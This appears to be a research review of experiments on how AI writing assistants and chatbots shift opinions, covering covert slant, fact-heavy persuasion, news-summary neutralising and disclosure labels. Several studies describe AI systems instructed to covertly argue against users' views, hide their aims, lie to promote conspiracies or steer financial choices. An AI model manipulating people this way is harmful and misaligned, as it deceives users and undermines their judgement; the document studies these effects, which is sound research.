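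About 30 percent of the assistant's users in the first 2026 experiment accepted none of its suggestions, and Dolan reports that their views shifted too. Williams-Ceci's own statement is less definite. She says that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could mean only that they were counted in the average. If their views did shift, people can be influenced without copying the model's words.

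This could still be self-persuasion if the suggestions changed what people wrote in their own words. Bhat and colleagues looked for this in 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment. Each additional suggestion about a topic was associated with 4.4 more words on that topic in the finished post, and with about two more words that participants had typed themselves.

Those figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. The model continued whatever the participant had written, so someone already writing about bullying would get more suggestions about bullying. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one wrote more about connecting with others around the world.

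Participants may also have taken the suggestions as a sign of what experts or most people think. In 2023, 84 percent of those who shared the assistant's opinion said it was knowledgeable, and only 15 percent of those it contradicted said it wasn't. One interviewee said they started believing the assistant because its vocabulary sounded like that of someone "learned".

However, the researchers had presented the assistant as a tool, not a person, and participants' comments showed no sign that they felt obliged to agree with it. Politeness is therefore an unlikely cause, but people can defer to an expert without feeling obliged to. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same suggestions and varying whether they seem to come from an expert, a crowd or a simple program. The 2023 experiment had no such comparison, so this explanation is the least tested.

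Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner. This explains part of the slant in the posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, posts by participants who wrote for less than 160 seconds differed by 0.38 from posts by people writing alone, while posts by those who took four to six minutes differed by 0.20. People chose how long to spend, so the quick writers may have differed in other ways too.

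People wrote 63 percent of their sentences without the assistant and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from it. Bhat and colleagues found that accepted suggestions made up about 31 percent of people's text on average, but people finished only about 7.5 percent sooner because they spent time reading suggestions.

The wish to save effort also can't directly explain the survey results, since choosing one answer takes no more work than choosing another. But it could affect them indirectly, because someone who accepts a one-sided sentence to save time has still put it in their own essay, and may later come to agree with it.

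### Why warnings did not help

In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that they told people the AI was biased "and nothing helped".

Accounts of the warning differ. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which is much vaguer than telling someone that the suggestions favour one side. The groups may also have been too small to show a modest benefit. If the researchers divided the 1,097 participants evenly between writing alone, an assistant without a warning, an early warning and a late one, each group had only about 270 people, and the study could easily have missed the effect of a warning that reduced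 the shift by a quarter.

Still, there are good reasons to expect a general warning to fail. Most people thought the suggestions were balanced, so they may not have known which sentences the warning was about. When the warning comes after the task, the essay's arguments may already feel like the writer's own.

Warnings can reduce an AI's influence in other tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people judged whether tissue samples showed a disease, first with an AI's recommendations and then alone. A message stressing that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias. That task has a correct answer, and people can check each recommendation against the image. A writing assistant's suggestion about the death penalty may contain no error to find, even if the assistant never mentions the other side.

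Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to each biased suggestion. Bhat and colleagues propose offering several alternatives instead of a single polished sentence, and moving suggestions that could change the argument to a sidebar. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before asking an AI for help. These ideas fit the evidence that suggestions interrupt people before they have worked out what they think, but no experiment like those on warnings supports them.

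### Ordinary assistants and everyday use

Each of these experiments involved a single writing session, with a survey soon afterwards. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of persuasive conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. If co-writing effects faded at the same rate, the 2023 effect of about 0.2 would fall to about 0.08 in that time. But people use real assistants every day, and repeated suggestions could maintain or increase the effect.

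The participants were paid to write about a subject someone else had chosen, so they had less reason to defend their own position than a person writing to a politician or arguing with a friend. Some may have guessed what the researchers wanted, though only about 14 percent in the 2023 study mentioned that it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

The biggest difference from everyday use is how one-sided the assistants were. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant, while most commercial assistants have no instruction to take a side, though they can still lean towards one. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve people's posts on contested topics while keeping their meaning. Classifiers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Most models shifted the average score on most topics.

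Some of this may be general enthusiasm, not political opinion. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and to every other topic except atheism. Ordinary assistants can also make writing less opinionated. In an experiment reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote about whether money buys happiness. Those who relied heavily on a model were 68.9 percent more likely to produce a neutral essay than those who wrote without one, as judged by another model.

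A biased assistant does not always pass its bias on to writers. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes mixed results on gender stereotypes. In one experiment, people kept writing stereotyped stories even though the model suggested single words that went against the stereotypes. Single words may be too little to redirect a writer, whereas the opinion experiments offered whole arguments. A study of German students found no gender bias in their texts, but the assistant's suggestions had shown none either, so the study could not test whether bias spreads.

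Even a weak slant could matter if many people use the same assistant and read each other's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this with a standard formula from the study of social influence. If everyone starts with the same opinion, *x*₀, and an assistant edits every post, each round of posting changes the current opinion *x* to

*x*′ = λ·*x*₀ + (1 − λ)·[*m*·*x* + (1 − *m*)·ν]

Here λ is how stubbornly people stick to their starting opinion, ν is the opinion the assistant pulls toward, and *m* is how much of the writer's opinion remains after the edit. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, ν is 1 and *m* is 0.9. The assistant then changes a post that expresses 0.5 into one that expresses 0.55. If people are easily influenced (λ = 0.2), their opinion eventually settles at about 0.64, a shift nearly three times the size of the edit. If they are stubborn (λ = 0.8), it settles at about 0.51.

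The researchers also ran simulations on data from real social networks and again found that small biases could grow. But the result depends on how many posts the assistant edits and how readily people follow their neighbours. Neither the model nor the simulations measured changes in real people's opinions.

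## An eight-week field experiment with a covertly slanted chatbot

The experiments with writing assistants each measured the effect of a single session. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups:

- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally
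- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a two-choice question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation therefore had about 11 times the effect in standard deviations. The ratio is higher in percentage points, at about 21, partly because the 1 point is rounded.

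The covert chatbot gave supporters of the policy arguments against it and opponents arguments for it. The 0.034 is the average movement away from each person's starting view, so it doesn't mean that the group as a whole moved left or right.

The covert effect may well be zero. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, each group had about 1,053 people, and the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two groups is roughly

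1.96 × √(2 / 1,053) = 0.085

The true effect could then be from about −0.05 to 0.12. The real margin is probably narrower, because the researchers knew people's earlier views and could adjust for them. Even an effect of 0.12 would be only a third of the open conversation's effect, so the contrast between the two is much more certain than the exact size of the covert effect.

### Rare exposure, weak slant or resistance

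The covert chatbot could influence only people who brought up the policy, but the average includes everyone in the group:

average shift = share of people who raised the policy × average shift among those people

If a covert exchange moved people as much as the open conversation did, about 9 percent of people (0.034 / 0.36) would have to have raised the policy to produce the average shift of 0.034. If everyone raised it, the covert exchanges must have been about a tenth as effective as the open conversation. The two average shifts fit either explanation, or a mixture of both.

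It would be fairer to compare people in the covert group who raised the policy with people who raised it with the unmodified chatbot, because the two sets should be alike up to the first slanted answer. Comparing them with people in the covert group who didn't raise it would not show whether the slanted answers changed their views, because people who discuss economics with a chatbot may differ in other ways.

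Rare exposure is plausible because people use chatbots for many things, and most of their conversations over eight weeks probably had nothing to do with one particular economic policy. Few people want to talk about politics even when somebody else starts the conversation. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

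A weaker slant is also plausible, because a chatbot that has to stay covert can't argue very hard. If someone asks for help with a household budget and mentions a new tax, the chatbot can add a sentence about the tax's drawbacks, but a long case against it would look odd. When a conversation is openly about a policy, the chatbot can spend every message on it.

Resistance is the least likely of the three explanations. Because participants were randomly assigned, the open group should have held their views about as firmly as the covert group, yet a single conversation changed the open group's views substantially. Firm opinions therefore can't explain why the covert chatbot had such a small effect. Participants might have resisted for another reason, such as noticing the slant and resenting it, but other experiments give little sign that knowing an AI's aim makes people harder to persuade. In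 one, described below, telling people beforehand that a chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference.

People may argue less with a chatbot than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI's position was fixed, so participants may have seen no point in trying to change it. However, few people care deeply about when to exercise, and they might argue more about an issue that matters to them, such as a tax.

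Timing may also have widened the gap. The open conversation came last, so the researchers probably measured its effect soon afterwards, whereas some of the covert exchanges would have been weeks old. If the open conversation's effect had shrunk to between 36 and 42 percent of its initial size after a month, as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, it would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.13 or 0.15, still around four times the covert effect.

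### What makes open persuasion work

If people are persuaded mainly by loaded wording, having to stay covert should hardly limit a chatbot, since it can put "lavish" or "supposedly" into almost any answer. It would limit the chatbot much more if people respond mainly to facts and reasons, which take up more space and look like an argument.

The *Levers* study, whose experiment with 19 models Simon describes, suggests that facts make a chatbot more persuasive. Its researchers randomly gave each model one of eight persuasion strategies, and asking for many facts and plenty of evidence worked best. Simon adds that tailoring answers to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference. Conversation was more persuasive than a single written message, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect.

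Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this more directly in *Just the Facts*. In their first experiment, 1,290 American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then tried to talk them out of it. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which changes made GPT-4 less persuasive.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
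| --- | --- |
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to be as brief as possible while still persuasive | 13.8 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed reliably from the standard one. Its replies still described the theory as false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, they prompted people who doubted the official account of September 11 to think about the victims. They contained fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

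Even the 3.8 points probably overstate the model's effect without facts. In a second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, belief fell by 1.4 points among participants who had only talked about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. Subtracting that leaves about 2.4 points, but this is only a rough correction because the two experiments used different models and samples.

The experiment has two main limits. The instruction to avoid facts also removed reasoning and references to sources, so we can't tell whether facts, reasoning or sources mattered most. The other comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. Telling people about the AI's aim might therefore have reduced its effect modestly without the study detecting it.

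A single message that addressed the participant's own reasons had about 79 percent of the effect of the full conversation, although the estimate is uncertain and ranges from 58 to 101 percent. This is relevant to articles and summaries, which are also one-way, but the message was tailored to one person's beliefs and an encyclopedia article is not.

### Champion debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

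Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people with good reason to be persuasive. In the first three studies, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The table shows how much more their ratings shifted than those of people who had chatted about something non-political, and how much further the AI models moved ratings than the humans did.

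| Human persuaders | Shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win cash prizes. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

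The researchers also made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 55 words instead of 294, roughly as much as a debater wrote. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and participants' ratings of learning and argument strength fell more than their ratings of enjoyment.

Across the different kinds of human and AI persuader, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect (*R*² = 0.89), but this figure comes from only 13 averages. The debaters also fit the pattern poorly. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54 percent, which implies that they made about 4.6 afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The debaters must have persuaded more per claim, perhaps by choosing better ones.

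An earlier comparison had linked an AI's persuasive advantage over humans to its use of maximizers, words like "completely". But in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI models used fewer maximizers and other intensifying words than the human persuaders. They also used fewer hedges, which should have made them sound more certain. Controlling for all these differences in wording did not reduce the AI's advantage.

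None of these studies kept the facts constant and changed only the loaded adjectives and verbs. They show that removing facts and reasons takes away most of an AI's persuasive effect, and that emphatic wording doesn't explain why an AI is more persuasive than a human. Wording could still have a small effect, which would be easiest to find in short factual texts, where the AI has no room to make 37 claims.

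### Limits of the case for facts

In these studies, a "fact" means a checkable statement, whether or not it is true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (*R*² = 0.75) than the total number of claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (*r* = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

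An AI can therefore use the same method to spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the models to argue for or against it, and allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative. Later corrections undid the effect. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

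More information does not always help. The brief version in *Just the Facts* had half as many words as the standard one and about a third fewer claims, yet it worked at least as well. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that finding the right counterevidence may matter more than supplying a lot of it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. As a group, the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Telling the models to rely on information made only some of them more persuasive, which suggests that the best strategy depends partly on the model.

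The evidence that facts persuade is also stronger for opinions than for actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured outcomes such as signing petitions. Conversations full of information were the best at changing attitudes but were less effective at getting people to act. An AI's effect on what people think may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect on what they do.

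However, an AI can get people to act if it gives them the right kind of information. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with experts, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a much smaller step than changing a vote. Claude Opus 4.6, told to explain concretely what a donation achieves, raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

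### Why laboratory studies may overstate the danger

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political risk, because no one has to have an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Participants in the experiments are paid to have one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies of policy views, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, a long time to read arguments for a policy you oppose.

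*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes this argument about digital content in general. A message's total effect depends on its effect per person and how many people it reaches. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reach varies much more than persuasiveness. A message is very rarely twice as persuasive as its rivals, but one post can easily have a thousand times as many readers as another. CopyCop's rewritten news stories, which hardly anyone shared, had almost no reach.

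Laboratory conditions may also affect how people respond during a conversation. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, on a study of voters in three countries, notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to a real campaign. PsyPost, reporting on a related study, adds that the research setting may have made the chatbot seem more neutral. A voter who gets an unexpected text from a party's chatbot has less reason to trust it.

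Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects outside the laboratory and finds almost none. In the US elections of November 2026, one campaign that used AI for text conversations got replies from only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

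The reply rate is useful evidence, although it comes from a single campaign. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that used AI-powered texts to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so a low rate of long conversations does not necessarily mean the attempt failed.

Tadepalli's argument from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90 percent. He argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. However, the laboratory studies found large effects for conversations, not advertisements. Polls also miss for many reasons, and an error of four points would hide a real shift of half a point towards Republicans.

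When people are persuaded, the effect also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer, since an earlier study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no substantial fading after two months.

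In May 2026, before the eight-week experiment appeared, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that most people would go on consuming little political news and that lasting, large-scale change in public opinion would remain difficult. Velez is an author of both papers, so the experiment is not an independent test of that prediction. But the experimenters registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis that favoured their expectations.

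### When a small shift could still matter

A change of one percentage point can matter when a chatbot has a very large audience. If a billion people used a slanted chatbot and one in a hundred changed sides on a policy, that would be 10 million people, more than any human campaign could talk to individually.

This calculation is uncertain because it multiplies an effect that may be zero. It also assumes that the chatbot argues against everyone's view, as the experimental one did. Someone trying to win a vote would argue for only one side, and people already on that side could not switch to it.

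Consider a referendum in which half of the voters use the slanted chatbot and half of those users start on the other side. If one in a hundred of these opponents changes sides, support rises by

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point

Every voter who switches adds one vote to one side and takes one from the other, so the gap between the two sides changes by half a point. That could decide a very close referendum but would not change the result of most. A slant that stayed in place for years might do more if its effects built up faster than they faded, but the eight-week experiment showed little sign of this.

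Open persuasion could have a larger effect in an election if campaigns could get people to take part. In the three-country study of voters, chatbots moved candidate ratings by about ten points in Canada and Poland but only a little more than two in the United States, according to Smithsonian Magazine. American voters may have held firmer views, though the studies also differed in candidates and timing.

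Lower costs could make campaigns try harder. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Most of the saving comes from the conversation itself, and campaigns still have to pay for people's attention.

A covert chatbot is probably most dangerous when people ask about the thing it is slanted on. They are already attentive, which campaigns struggle to achieve, and a long answer full of reasons does not look suspicious. Shopping is one example. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book with either a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that it was promoting certain books. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI can influence what people buy.

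The effect can be large when people have little prior opinion, as with financial advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better whatever the investor preferred. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in the choice did not weaken its influence. Paid human advisers also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but by significantly less.

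These participants had never seen the funds before, whereas people in the eight-week experiment already had a view on the policy. Unfamiliar political questions, such as a technical measure on a local ballot, may be more like choosing a fund, because most voters have no existing opinion on them. Some voters will ask a chatbot to explain such a measure. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about an issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

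A field experiment could test this by giving people a chatbot before a local vote and slanting its answers on one obscure measure. Researchers would need to record who asked about the measure and compare them with people who asked an unmodified chatbot about it. They would also have to use a simulated ballot or correct the slant before voting began, since the experiment could otherwise change a real result.

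Whoever controls a widely used chatbot would not need to persuade anyone to start a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if every campaign had access to the same models, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models will argue for. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* is sceptical in general, but it identifies state control over AI development as one of the areas where political effects are likely to be greatest, because a government could build its preferred account of events into the technology. Most people who asked such a model about history or current affairs would be looking for information and would have no reason to think the answer was meant to persuade them.

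## Neutral rewriting, disclosure and law

Readers who don't suspect that a text is slanted have no reason to correct for it, so most proposed remedies depend on someone other than the reader. A tool can rewrite the text in neutral language, readers can learn from a label what the text is meant to do, and a law or company policy can limit the slant that developers build in. Experiments published in 2026 tested rewriting and labels, and the simplest version of each had no detectable effect.

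### Milder words and rephrased headlines

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested whether American conservatives would trust a liberal outlet more after a language model had toned down its headlines. They took 20 opinion headlines, each with a short description, from MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel. A group of 121 conservatives rated them, and the researchers kept the ten the group trusted least.

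In one experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini could only replace emotional words with milder ones. In the other, it could rephrase whole sentences:

- Original: "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate"
- Milder words: "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate"
- Rephrased: "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination"

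The first experiment had 176 Republicans, and the second had 176 Republicans and 172 Democrats. Everyone read all ten headlines, each randomly shown in its original or rewritten form. They rated from 1 to 7 how trustworthy each headline was, how completely it told the story and how open they were to its perspective. Afterwards they rated its bias against their own side from 0 to 6.

The researchers also asked o3-mini to predict the results by playing the participants. Each simulated participant had the age, gender, race and attitude scores of a real one and rated the same headlines. The table shows how much rewriting changed the ratings of real and simulated Republicans.

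| Rating | Milder words: real | Milder words: simulated | Rephrased: real | Rephrased: simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Open to its perspective | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

All the changes were statistically significant except those in the first column. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small effect from milder words, since the 95 percent interval for trust ran from −0.07 to 0.17. Rephrasing raised trust by about 0.24 standard deviations, based on the spread of ratings in the earlier test of the headlines. It also raised Democrats' trust slightly, and they didn't rate the rephrased headlines worse on any measure.

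When 100 other conservatives saw both versions side by side, they rated the originals as more biased (63.1 out of 100, compared with 59.4 for the milder versions). But people reading the news normally see only one version.

Feroz and Kunst conclude that readers respond more to how a headline presents an issue than to individual words. That is plausible, but the rephrased headlines are not a good test of neutral language, because the prompt asked o3-mini for "a conservative communication style". The rephrased text uses "viewed as", which turns an accusation into somebody's opinion. According to the original description, Trump's order would make it easier for businesses to discriminate in hiring. In the new one, the White House "intends to simplify hiring regulations", which describes the order favourably.

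Conservative raters who compared the versions said a factual claim had changed in 38.1 percent of their judgements of the rephrased headlines and 24.0 percent of their judgements of the milder ones. Changing even a single word can alter a claim. An executive order is an action, so calling it "criticism" instead of an "attack" makes it sound like only talk. The effects on trust remained when the researchers adjusted for how similar in meaning raters found each pair, but this doesn't show that the rewrites were accurate.

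The experiments used ten headlines from one outlet and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about the issues. Feroz and Kunst also warn that rephrasing could make people more receptive to false stories, and recommend using it only on text that someone has already checked.

### Why the models overestimated their success

Five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, also predicted that milder words would work. Newer models did no better, and in the second experiment GPT-5 made the largest overestimates on three of the four ratings. Three of the six models predicted that liberals would react badly to the rephrased headlines, but liberals did not.

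The study doesn't establish the cause, but its first experiment offers a clue. Among real Republicans, people who were one standard deviation more familiar with a topic trusted the headline 0.87 points more. Among simulated Republicans with the same familiarity scores, the difference was 0.03. A model simulating a reader has little information beyond the profile and the text, so its responses probably depend far more on wording than a person's do.

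Rephrasing raised trust most among people with little trust in the media. All six models instead predicted a larger gain among people who identified strongly with their political side, but the human data showed no such pattern.

Feroz and Kunst's first experiment shows that a model's estimate can improve while readers' ratings stay the same. This is a problem for developers who use one model to check another's neutral rewrites, as *AutoJourn*'s developers did.

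### News summaries in web browsers

Many people may already be reading toned-down news without having asked for it. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) studied the summary functions in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. They collected political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025 by 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In early 2026 they had each browser summarize all 13,777 articles, which produced 41,331 summaries.

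GPT-5.2 rated the ideology, anger and fear in both the articles and the summaries, and another classifier rated negative tone. On average, 30.8 percent of articles with an ideological lean got a less slanted summary, and 56.1 percent of angry articles got a less angry one. The study reports that only 2.6 percent of neutral articles got a summary with a lean, but also that 94.7 percent got a neutral one, which leaves 5.3 percent. The 2.6 percent figure appears to be an average of the shifts to the left and to the right.

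Neutral articles outnumbered slanted ones, so adding slant to even a small fraction of them cancels some of the reduction. The overall shares show the net result.

| Share of texts with | Original articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ideological lean | 60.8% | 74.8% | 67.9% | 62.7% |
| No negative tone | 50.9% | 64.7% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| No anger | 40.5% | 79.8% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
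| No fear | 22.4% | 34.7% | 28.2% | 27.6% |

All three browsers made the news much less angry. Their effect on political slant was smaller and depended on the browser. Comet barely changed the amount of right-leaning text. Of the 13,777 articles it summarized, 2,477 leaned right, compared with 2,469 of the summaries.

Edge reduced slant the most, but unevenly. Its summaries were more neutral than the originals for 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet reduced slant about equally for both sides. All three browsers toned down support for Republicans more often than criticism of them (41.2 versus 22.6 percent on average). For Democrats, both figures were about a third.

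The articles themselves may explain part of this. Xia and colleagues read 20 of them closely and found that support for a party often came through in positive framing or one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses, while criticism was more often the substance of the article. But Edge also introduced its summary as "neutral" for 6.6 percent of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 percent of pro-Democratic ones. A tool like this can make individual articles less slanted and still favour one side across everything a person reads.

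These results depend on a model's ratings. In a check of 25 articles and their summaries, those ratings matched a human annotator's 80 percent of the time for ideology and 74 percent for fear. Summaries also have less room for opinion than articles, and a comparison with human-written summaries would show how much of the change comes from length alone. Xia and colleagues did not test readers, and Feroz and Kunst's results suggest that people may not respond to a difference that a model detects.

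The summaries were mostly accurate. The articles fully supported 82.8 percent of the sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. The remaining sentences contained something the articles could not confirm. About 1 percent of sentences were entirely invented, but in a sample of 90 summaries that an annotator checked by hand, nine contained at least one such sentence.

### When a neutral version loses something true

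A tool that removes judgements will also remove some that the evidence supports. DCWeekly called the war in Ukraine a "series of clashes", which would pass almost any test of tone, but "invasion" is more accurate. A tool given only the sentence can't check which word reliable sources use.

Xia and colleagues give a milder example. Comet wrote that an article argued it was misleading to blame Trump for something. Edge wrote that the same article discussed whether Trump was responsible and argued that the criticism oversimplified the facts. If the writer did call the criticism misleading, Edge's calmer version understates the claim.

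Emotion can be informative too. Xia and colleagues point out that journalists use tone and emphasis to show how urgent or important an event is. A summary of a wildfire that removes all alarm may leave readers less prepared for it. Shortening can also make the tone stronger by cutting context. An MSNBC article covered a promise to send Americans "DOGE dividend checks" in 20 paragraphs, with quotes from both sides and detailed arithmetic, but the summaries opened by saying that the payments would almost certainly not happen.

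One alternative is to leave the text alone and show readers how it leans. Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Media Bias Detector*, describe a website that uses a language model to label the topic, tone and political lean of leading stories from ten publishers. They argue that there is generally no agreed true version to judge a single article against, so the site lets people compare publishers. Such comparisons can reveal what a publisher rarely covers, which no rewriting tool can do. But people have to visit the site and take the time to compare. Wang and colleagues asked 13 experts and 150 news consumers about the tool, but the answers don't show how many readers would use it regularly.

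### Labelling the machine and disclosing its aim

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested two kinds of label on 1,500 British adults in late July 2026. Participants rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, and then rated the policy again. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, instructed to argue for the policy using facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. It behaved the same way for everyone, and only the label differed.

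| What participants saw | People | Rise in support, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No label | 509 | 12.6 |
| A card and banner saying that they were talking to an AI | 494 | 13.1 |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

Telling people with a label that they were talking to an AI made no detectable difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8 percent remembered it, but it gave them no new information. In every group, at least 98 percent said that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5 percent of those who saw no label believed they had seen one.

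The fuller card said that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and had been told not to reveal this aim. It also named the position the chatbot would defend and showed the instructions themselves. People who saw this card shifted 6.8 points less than people who saw only the AI label, with a 95 percent interval of 4.4 to 9.3. They argued more with the chatbot in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

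This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts* and the writing-assistant experiments, in which warnings made no reliable difference. But the fuller card named the position in advance and revealed that the chatbot was hiding something, which is a stronger reason for distrust than a general warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested these together, so we can't tell which mattered. *Just the Facts* could also have missed an effect of several points.

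The size of the reduction is uncertain as well. Every participant talked to a persuasive chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much ratings would have risen without one. People who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may also prefer to report that it didn't. The card stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and its effect could wear off if people saw one before every conversation.

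Disclosure also hurts an honest campaign. Participants who saw the fuller card thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The card presumably makes people more resistant to good arguments as well as bad ones, so a smaller shift in their views doesn't prove that they made better decisions.

Campaigns have little reason to disclose their aims voluntarily, and people like CopyCop's operators would ignore a requirement to do so. Disclosing intent also does nothing about latent slant, because nobody intended it.

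### The EU's rules on transparency and manipulation

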